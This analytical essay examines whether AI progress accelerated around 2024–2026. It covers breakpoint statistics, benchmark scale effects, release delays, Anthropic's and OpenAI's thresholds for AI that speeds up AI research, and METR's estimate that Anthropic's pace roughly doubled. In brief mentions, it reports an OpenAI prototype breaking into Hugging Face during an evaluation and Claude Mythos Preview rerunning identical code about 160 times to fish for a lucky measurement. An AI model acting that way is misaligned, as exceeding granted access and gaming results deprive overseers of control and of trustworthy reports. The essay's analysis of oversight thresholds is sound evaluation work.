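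The method was fast, but it raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had happened by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought the odds were one to four beforehand should still consider an acceleration less likely than not. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation and combining it with other evidence.

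They also ran it on real data, where it placed a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, close to Epoch AI's result from similar data. That ratio is below their threshold of 2, so their rule would not have counted the 2024 acceleration as detected.

An analyst who reruns a test after every release is more likely to get a false alarm, because each run is another chance for a fluke, as in a search over dates. Climate researchers have the same problem when they check a growing temperature record for faster warming. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) fixes the start date, tests every window that begins there, and generates artificial records without acceleration. It then compares each real result with the largest result that such a record produces across all the windows. An AI company could do the same with its series of models if it decided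 in advance when to test.

### Whether the benchmarks bend the line

Even a break that passes every test may come from the scale used to measure capability. Sceptics of AI capability scales suspect that this happened in 2024, when researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning around the time that reasoning models arrived. These benchmarks may separate models more sharply than older ones do, so the same improvement produces a larger rise in the score. If an index does not fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to accelerate when models move from the old benchmarks to the new ones.

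METR's tasks have a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take a person seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer tasks that combine many steps. As with exact-match scores, if a model has to get every step right, a rise from 90 to 95 percent on single steps becomes a rise from 35 to 60 percent on a ten-step task. METR's method still fits one curve per model across both groups.

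The sceptics have some evidence for this. In the capabilities index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme values together. METR's series rises more steeply if one uses only the long tasks. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes *lowers* its time horizon by about 25 percent. A single curve is fitted to the short and long tasks, and without the short failures it becomes steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. WeirdML, a single benchmark not joined together from different sets of tasks, shows no acceleration. If the sceptics are right, the capabilities index and METR's series share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence.

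The timing makes METR's seam a strained explanation for the break that Epoch AI found in October 2024. In Epoch AI's copy of the METR data, GPT-4 already had an average score of 36 percent in March 2023, so the best models had moved well into the long tasks about nineteen months before the break. The sceptics could reply that the seam is gradual, since a model can solve some long tasks while it still fails some short ones, but models had largely passed it by early 2023.

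Another distortion fits the timing of the acceleration better. Fithian and Nguyen found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model can cross that range with little improvement. The record rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and most of that rise came in 2024, so the distortion could exaggerate that year's growth. It would also make growth slow down once models had passed 30 minutes, but no lasting slowdown followed. The distortion may have moved the apparent date of the acceleration, but it can't account for the fast growth since.

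For the capabilities index, the objection is harder to assess. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper new benchmarks bend the trend only if the benchmarks' curves also differ in shape, or if the new benchmarks measure skills at which reasoning models are unusually good. One check by Ho and colleagues bears on the second possibility. Among benchmarks from 2024 and later, they compared those on which AI companies had publicly reported results with those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about 3 points on the public index, and the difference was small enough to be chance. This suggests that companies were not merely training for well-known tests. It doesn't show whether the newer benchmarks as a whole favour reasoning models, because both groups could favour them equally.

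Giving the same tasks to old and new models would avoid having to join results from different benchmarks. *TasteVal* does this with eight tasks and models from GPT-4 onwards, and its one significant break came in December 2025, not 2024. This shows that a fixed set of tasks can reveal an acceleration, but it is a weak test for one in 2024, since only three of the 17 models in the trend came out before 2025. A better test would include many more models from 2022 to 2024, with some tasks that the oldest models could solve and some that the newest could not.

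## Release dates and unreleased models

AI companies train and test models all the time, but outsiders see only the models a company chooses to show, and only when it chooses to show them. A chart of public scores therefore samples a mostly hidden process, and the timing of the samples affects how abrupt progress looks.

Suppose capability inside the companies grows at a steady rate *r*, and the public sees a new model every *T* years. Each release then raises the record by *r* × *T*. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the ECI, that is 2.3 points for releases two months apart and 14 for releases a year apart. The real series is similar. Epoch AI lists twelve new records between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, on average 53 days and 2.2 points apart. If the public had seen only the best model available each 12 September, the record would have gone from 136.64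 in 2024 to 150.00 in 2025. That step is twice the size of o1-mini's, although the underlying progress is the same.

The years-of-progress measure, *D*, subtracts the elapsed time, so it is zero under steady growth, no matter how rare releases are. But calculating *D* requires an estimate of *r*, which a quiet period can badly distort.

### GPT-4's year at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that no model had led for nearly as long since. The second-longest lead is 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

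One might expect a year without a new record to end with a large step, but Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.32 points above GPT-4. At 6 points a year, it was eleven months late. The distortion came with the record after that, when GPT-4 Turbo added 1.10 points 40 days later. An analyst who took the latest two records as the earlier trend would have had a rate of 0.33 points a year, and so

*D* = 1.10 / 0.33 − 0.11 = 3.2 years.

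By this calculation, a gain of about one point, well within the error of the scores, was a bigger jump than o1-mini's.

The length of the quiet period also depends on what counts as a new leader. Epoch AI counts any increase, and notes that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. The first models whose entire 90 percent intervals lay above GPT-4's were o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI released 18 months after GPT-4. If we treat o1-mini as GPT-4's direct successor, it gained 10.45 points in that time, or 7 points a year. That is close to Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models, so most of o1-mini's jump disappears.

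The list of leading models can change later, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In the data behind its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In the data from 1 September, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 led for so long either because it was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match or because competition was weaker then. Companies may also have had better models during that year and not shown them. The public scores are consistent with all three explanations.

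### When the delay varies

Subtracting elapsed time does not correct for a varying delay between finishing a model and showing it. Suppose a company finishes one model at time *f*₁ and releases it after a delay *d*₁, then finishes a better one at *f*₂ and releases it after *d*₂. With steady growth, the gain is worth *f*₂ − *f*₁ years of progress. The time between the releases is (*f*₂ + *d*₂) − (*f*₁ + *d*₁). Subtracting one from the other gives

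*D* = *d*₁ − *d*₂.

A constant delay cancels out. If the delay shrinks, the new model looks like a jump, and if it grows, the new model looks late. In this invented series, the company finishes a model every three months and gains 3.5 points each time:

| Model | Finished | Score | Held for | Released | Position against a 14-point trend from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | 150.0 | 4 months | May | – |
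| 2 | April | 153.5 | 4 months | August | On trend |
| 3 | July | 157.0 | 2 months | September | 2 months ahead |
| 4 | October | 160.5 | 5 months | March | 3 months behind |

A steadily shrinking release delay can also look like an acceleration. If the delay falls by two months for every year of internal progress, the public sees that year of progress in ten months, and the pace looks 20 percent faster than it is.

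A release delay can also hide a real jump. If a new model is *J* years ahead of trend inside the company, it appears to the public to be *D* = *J* + *d*₁ − *d*₂ years ahead, where *d*₁ is the predecessor's release delay and *d*₂ is the new model's. A model that is three months ahead will appear to be on trend if the company holds it back three months longer than its predecessor. This may happen often, because a much stronger model is likely to need more safety work before release.

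Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* mentions that companies also have commercial and competitive reasons to wait. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company planned to wait months before releasing a better version. One of its researchers explained that public releases now have to meet high requirements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. With so many reasons to wait, we have little basis for assuming that the delay is constant.

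### The two dates of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 in a presentation titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison (2024), covering the event live, correctly guessed from the title that the public would not get to try the model yet. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.06, which is 4.39 points above o1, released on 17 December 2024. At 14 points a year, that gain equals 115 days of progress. o3 was released 120 days after o1, which puts it roughly on trend (five days late), but it was announced only three days after o1's release, which puts it 112 days ahead.

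The choice of date also changes the verdict if one measures from Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which reaches 147.06 in late May 2025:

| Date used for o3 | Compared with o1 | Compared with the trend line | Inside the line's 90 percent band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 (release) | 5 days behind | 5 weeks ahead | Yes |
| 20 December 2024 (announcement) | 112 days ahead | 5 months ahead | No, almost 3 points above it |

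The leads over the line are larger because o1 was already about six weeks ahead of it.

Moving o3's date to December would also change the rest of the frontier series. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a record of 144.63 in March 2025, would never have held the record, and o1 would have led for three days.

However, the December date and the score of 147.06 belong to different versions of o3. The December preview, which handled only text according to ARC Prize, has no ECI score. It would have been on trend only if it were more than 4 points weaker on the index than the released version. That is possible, since OpenAI had four more months to improve the model. Developers may therefore still be improving a model during the delay before its release.

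### Adjusting for spacing and delay

Epoch AI tested its finding of an acceleration on four versions of the data. Two of them have one data point per release, so periods with more releases contribute more points. Keeping only the main numbered releases excludes minor variants, but companies decide which models get a new number.

The other two versions have one value for every day. One carries the best score forward until a new model beats it, which makes a switch to more frequent releases look like faster progress. The series stays flat between releases while capability keeps rising, so with steady growth of *r* points a year and releases *T* years apart, it is on average *r* × *T* / 2 points below the true level. At 14 points a year, the shortfall is 7 points when releases are a year apart and 1.2 points when they are two months apart. If companies switched from the first schedule to the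 second, the series would rise by almost 6 extra points with no change in the pace of progress. The last version avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. With steady growth, it gives the same line however far apart the releases are.

Interpolation works well for studying accelerations but poorly for finding jumps, because it spreads the 6.64 points that o1-mini added in a day over the preceding 84 days, as if capability had been climbing at 29 points a year. It also requires knowing the next record, so analysts cannot use it for the period since the latest one. All four versions rely on release dates, so none corrects for the delay.

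One way to allow for the delay is to treat a model's date as an interval. Epoch AI's data give o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, and give o1 a publication date of 5 December 2024 and a release date of 17 December 2024. o3 is five days behind trend if release dates are compared and 100 days ahead if publication dates are compared. Neither comparison makes o3 a discontinuity if the threshold is six months, but with a threshold of one month, the answer depends on which dates are used.

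Such an interval is still too short, because the company had the model before announcing it, and only the company knows when training ended. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shown the company's Astra model to politicians and regulators in Washington before it had a release date or a final name.

Keeping one company's series separate from the whole field's also helps. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.75 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. At 14 points a year, Fable 5 was almost four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. But it scored just 0.77 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 47 days old, so it was about four weeks behind the trend for the whole field. When several companies compete closely, one company's delay has less effect on the field's series because a rival's release can fill the gap. However, a leap by a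 company that was behind can be missing from the field's series entirely.

### Models held back in 2026

The jump in capability from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was largely a result of release decisions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because people could misuse the model for cyberattacks. In June, once it considered its safeguards strong enough, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It offered the restricted group Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and expected them to find it comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The public therefore got roughly the April level of capability two months late. In the meantime, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so its public models improved in small steps while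 a stronger model was already in use.

Even in June, the release did not cover everything the model could do. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. An outsider who runs a hacking benchmark on Fable 5 may thus be measuring its safeguards or an older model. A model can have one release date for programming and a later one, or none, for hacking. (Anthropic also suspended access to both new models for a time and then restored it.)

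OpenAI has published results from models that outsiders could not use. On 8 September 2026, it published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI described the internal model behind the proof as "significantly more capable" than the recently launched GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model, which it was still working to release, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

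Developers never release some of their models. Gizmodo reports that another OpenAI model, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, was a research prototype that the company never intended to release and has since deactivated. A series based on release dates would omit such a model, however capable it was.

### What outsiders can infer

A published result shows that an ability existed by a certain date, but not when it first appeared. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September, the company heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set its agents to work on all the open ones, inspired by the rumours and by a "step change in performance of our internal model". The agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The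 date therefore reflects when OpenAI decided to try, and the model may have been capable of the proof for some time before that.

The proof is also weak evidence of how far the internal model was ahead of public ones. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once and estimated the computing cost in the millions of dollars. Without a comparable run of GPT-6 Astra, nobody can tell how much of the result came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of public models, and had their own breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the internal model on their sessions with its coding tool, and reports getting no answer.

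The October release is more informative because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the papers form 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so a very large budget per problem can't explain these results.

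Calculating the size of a jump from the 9 percent requires GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the same problems at the same budget, and the dates on which OpenAI finished the two models. OpenAI's announcement gives neither. Its phrase "step change" suggests a jump inside the company, but steady progress would also have produced a large step if OpenAI had gone unusually long without a new internal model.

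### What dated disclosure would settle

A company could settle much of this by publishing the date training ended for each major internal model, including those it never releases, along with the model's scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, run with the same software and budget each time. Analysts could then calculate *D* from the dates training ended, so release delays would no longer affect it. Reporting the best internal score on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, would be better still, because the company could not choose a flattering moment.

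Mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, similarly want AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. These details would show how much inference compute a result took, but not when the company finished the model. The group also asked companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, because this puts the companies ahead of everyone else in the field. If the companies agreed, outsiders would lose one of their few sources of evidence with a date attached about what unreleased models can do.

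In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Because outsiders had chosen the problems and OpenAI attempted every one, it could not select only those its model solved. Such a test is hard to repeat because experts have to judge the proofs, and later models may train on the published solutions, so each new model would need new problems of known difficulty.

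Outsiders would also need to be able to verify the scores and dates, which companies have competitive reasons to keep secret. A company could help its competitors less by publishing the scores and dates six months late. That would be too late to warn anyone about a new model, but it would still show whether the model had been a jump in capability.

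## Tests that AI companies and outside evaluators use for acceleration

AI companies have internal scores and training dates that outsiders lack, so they can check for an acceleration before releasing a model. Anthropic runs such a check because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to its models' capabilities, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What the thresholds require

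Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the threshold as it stood in April 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

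Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because speeding up by hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't create the feedback loop. Anthropic can't measure AI's share directly, so it first checks whether the overall pace of progress has increased. If it hasn't, the company concludes that AI has not accelerated progress. If it has, the company investigates why. The conclusion that AI had no effect could be wrong. If good ideas became so hard to find that people alone would progress at half the old pace, AI could double their pace and the overall pace would stay the same.

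Anthropic's earlier rule-out tests were no longer useful because Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. The tests were research tasks that a model would probably have to manage before it could speed up research much, so failing them suggested that it couldn't. On one task, making language model training faster, Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52 times. Anthropic treats a speed-up of 4 times as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

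OpenAI's equivalent policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, sets a higher threshold. A model reaches the highest level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months, so a single early model would not be enough. Anthropic's example of a doubling requires a much smaller speedup and, in the April 2026 wording, does not specify how long it must last.

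Anthropic has since changed its wording. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to automated research rather than to compute or other inputs. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, but it is easier to show that AI is a plausible cause of a doubling than to show that AI alone produced one.

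### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to report a slope ratio for its own models. The company estimates scores on the AECI, its own version of the capabilities index, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. If a model can run at several levels of effort, Anthropic uses only its best score. It then keeps the Claude models that beat all earlier ones and fits one line up to a breakpoint and another after it. It does this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

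The lowest and highest results differ by more than a factor of two:

| Breakpoint | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

The earlier rate is nearly the same in both rows, so almost all of the difference comes from the later rate. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later line uses only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. A line through two scores always fits perfectly, so the fit can't reveal errors in them. Because the scores are only 61 days apart, an error of one point in either changes the later rate by 6 points a year.

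The slope ratio also depends on the date assigned to the model. The 8.4-point step read from Anthropic's chart, spread over 61 days, gives a rate of about 50 points a year and a slope ratio of 3.2. The same step would give 67.4 points a year if Mythos Preview had arrived after 45 days, around 22 March, instead of on 7 April. Anthropic may have used an earlier date, or the 8.4-point reading may be too low. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Dating the model from then would raise the ratio to about 10.

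To get error bars for the scores, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. The bars measure how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with a different collection. The bars for Mythos Preview are large because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models, but concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method.

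There is a further problem that better data would not fix. A slope ratio cannot distinguish an acceleration from a jump when the later segment is short. Suppose that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump of 5.8 points, and that progress before and after it ran at 13.6 points a year. The rate from Opus 4.6 to the newest model would then depend on how long one waits:

| Time since Opus 4.6 | Apparent later rate (points a year) | Slope ratio |
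|---|---|---|
| 61 days | 48 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 19 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 17 | 1.2 |

The ratio starts far above 2 and falls towards 1, even though the underlying pace never changes. If the pace had really doubled, the ratio would stay near 2.

### Whether every new model looked like a break

Anthropic also ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release date, it refitted the whole index with only the data available then and checked whether the newest model at the time looked like a break in the trend. If most models did, a high slope ratio for Mythos Preview would mean little. The system card describes this check but does not report its results.

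A simplified version is possible with public scores. The table takes five consecutive records on the public index, starting with o1-mini, and puts the breakpoint at the previous record each time. The earlier rate is the average since GPT-4. (Unlike Anthropic's check, it uses today's estimates of the old scores.)

| New record | Days since previous record | Rate over the last step (points a year) | Earlier rate (points a year) | Ratio |
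|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 84 | 28.9 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| o1 | 96 | 22.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 22 | 40.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

Three of the five have a ratio above Anthropic's lower figure of 1.86. o3's ratio is about the same as Mythos Preview's highest, even though o3 was only slightly ahead of the trend for reasoning models at its release. It scored 2.4 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's series is less prone to this because its frontier models are further apart, but a ratio of 4.3 from two models is still not good evidence of an acceleration.

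The lower figure, 1.86, is more informative because its later segment contains three models. But it also depends heavily on Mythos Preview, the last and highest of them.

### Anthropic's case against a doubling caused by AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace.

The most direct argument is that people made the advances behind the gain. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Outsiders cannot check this because the company keeps the details of the advances secret, though it gave its external reviewers more information.

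Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is backward-looking. If AI did help to build Mythos Preview, that help came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution to its successors was not yet known. This is a fair defence of that model, but it is less reassuring about the company, because in a feedback loop each model helps to build the next. A test that depends on the next model's score also detects the loop one model late.

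Another reason was Anthropic's estimate that productivity gains from AI had less than doubled the overall pace of research. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). But a researcher who has ideas four times as fast still has to wait for computing power to test them. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

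That last figure is the most disputed part of the argument. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. If AI speeds up researchers by a factor *u*, algorithms then improve √*u* times as fast. Growth in training compute contributes the rest of AI progress and does not speed up. If *s* is the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms, the overall pace is

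*P* = (1 − *s*) + *s*√*u*.

Cotra thinks that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which corresponds to an *s* of between a half and two thirds. Squaring 2.5 and 3 gives the uplift needed for a doubling, about 6 to 9. Replacing the square root in the same formula with an exponent of about 0.25 to 0.3 would give Anthropic's figure of 40, and would mean that extra research labour achieves much less when compute is fixed.

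The disagreement doesn't change the verdict for a fourfold uplift, because every estimate of the overall pace is less than twice the normal one. Cotra's formula gives 1.5 to 1.7 times the normal pace, and Greenblatt estimates 1.75. By autumn, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. At that level, Cotra's formula gives 2.2 to 2.6, while the lower exponents give about 1.6. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed to keep progress at twice the old pace rises over time and is perhaps 10 times by now.

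The survey answers are weak evidence. The Mythos Preview poll was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and it offered fixed options and an example answer that could have influenced people. Code output is a check that doesn't rely on self-reports. METR researcher Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and "more than twice" is consistent with a factor of either 4 or 12.

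Anthropic's remaining reason was that the large contributions credited to Mythos Preview in early reports looked smaller on inspection. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it followed up only on claims of large achievements. The follow-ups could therefore lower the estimate of AI's contribution but were unlikely to raise it.

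Anthropic based its decision mainly on a fifth reason, its daily experience that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones. In one example, the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Mythos Preview did better in an external test, where it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, twice as many as Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement them. But the task was well defined and its results were easy to check, which is not true of much research. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

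### METR's criticism of the earlier argument

METR had found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR said the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

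METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for AI replacing its researchers could miss a doubling in the speed of research by people working with AI. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal monitoring for acceleration.

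The April system card publishes the method and results of the slope-ratio test and considers whether Mythos Preview could accelerate research without replacing researchers. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because so much talent and compute already go into improving models that a narrow skill would have to be extraordinary to double the pace. But Anthropic's survey on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher had only 18 participants. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

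### Different verdicts on the same model

Estimates of Mythos Preview's position range from slightly behind trend to about seven months ahead. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic drew a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

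| Measure | Baseline | Position of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's own frontier models | About 5 months ahead |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Trend on the same benchmarks | About 7 months ahead |
| AECI converted to the public index | Best models from all companies | 1 to 2 months ahead |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon, at least 16 hours | Opus 4.6, with a doubling every 105 days | Half a month behind, or better |

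METR's measurement of Mythos Preview's time horizon is compatible with both Anthropic's figure of a five-month lead and no lead at all. The 95 percent interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and on trend that would grow to about 18 hours in 61 days. A horizon of 8.5 hours would put Mythos Preview nearly four months behind trend, and one of 55 hours would put it more than five months ahead. METR gave the central figure only as "at least 16 hours" because its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

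The cybersecurity index differs because it covers the field where Mythos Preview improved most. The model solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from the hacking benchmark Cybench. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. A general index averages such gains with smaller gains in other fields.

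The estimates of five months and of one or two months differ mainly because one uses Anthropic's own earlier models as the baseline and the other uses the whole field's. Anthropic's models are the relevant baseline for a threshold about its own research, while the whole field's are better for measuring how far the best available AI has moved. Neither comparison shows what caused the step, and model size may be part of the cause, since Mythos Preview was probably much larger than Opus 4.6.

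### What Claude Opus 4.7 showed

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored 1.0 point above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend and within the usual error. Some observers took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research.

Opus 4.7 could not have shown much about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only seven weeks before the announcement, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably finished by then. Opus 4.7 also could not change the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the method leaves out models that do not advance the frontier.

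Opus 4.7's ordinary score suggests that the jump came from something specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size. If Anthropic had found a method that improved all its models equally, and had used it in time for Opus 4.7, that model should also have scored well above the old line. However, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case the smaller model might have scored below the trend without them.

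### METR's assessment in November 2026

Later models make it possible to check whether the bend lasted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. METR ran its own investigation inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Its team did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

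METR put the breakpoint at October 2025 and estimated that AECI scores had since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its headline estimate of roughly a doubling comes from this result. At that rate, Anthropic would have made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The later segment covers a full year and includes internal models the public has not seen, so the estimate does not depend on a single step over 61 days.

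A one-off jump at Mythos Preview is now a less convincing explanation, but still possible. If progress had otherwise stayed at 13.6 points a year, a 5.8-point jump in the middle of the year would produce a ratio of 1.4, measured from the start to the end of the year. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores would exaggerate the jump and give a ratio of about 1.6. METR's ratio of 1.9 is higher than both, but the lower end of its interval is not.

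Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, Mowshowitz accepts that one could still see a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The dates of the unreleased models have to be comparable with those of older models. If Anthropic usually released models three months after finishing them, and the older points used release dates while the newest used completion dates, fifteen months of steady progress would appear to have taken twelve, making the pace look 25 percent faster than it was.

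METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable changes to the analysis. Including models from all developers reduces it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The second explanation would not cast doubt on the doubling at Anthropic.

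The baseline for the doubling has also caused some confusion. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story in Scripps News, described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. A year before the report was November 2025, when the faster period in METR's analysis had already begun.

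*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR acknowledges that many of the redacted findings have several plausible interpretations.

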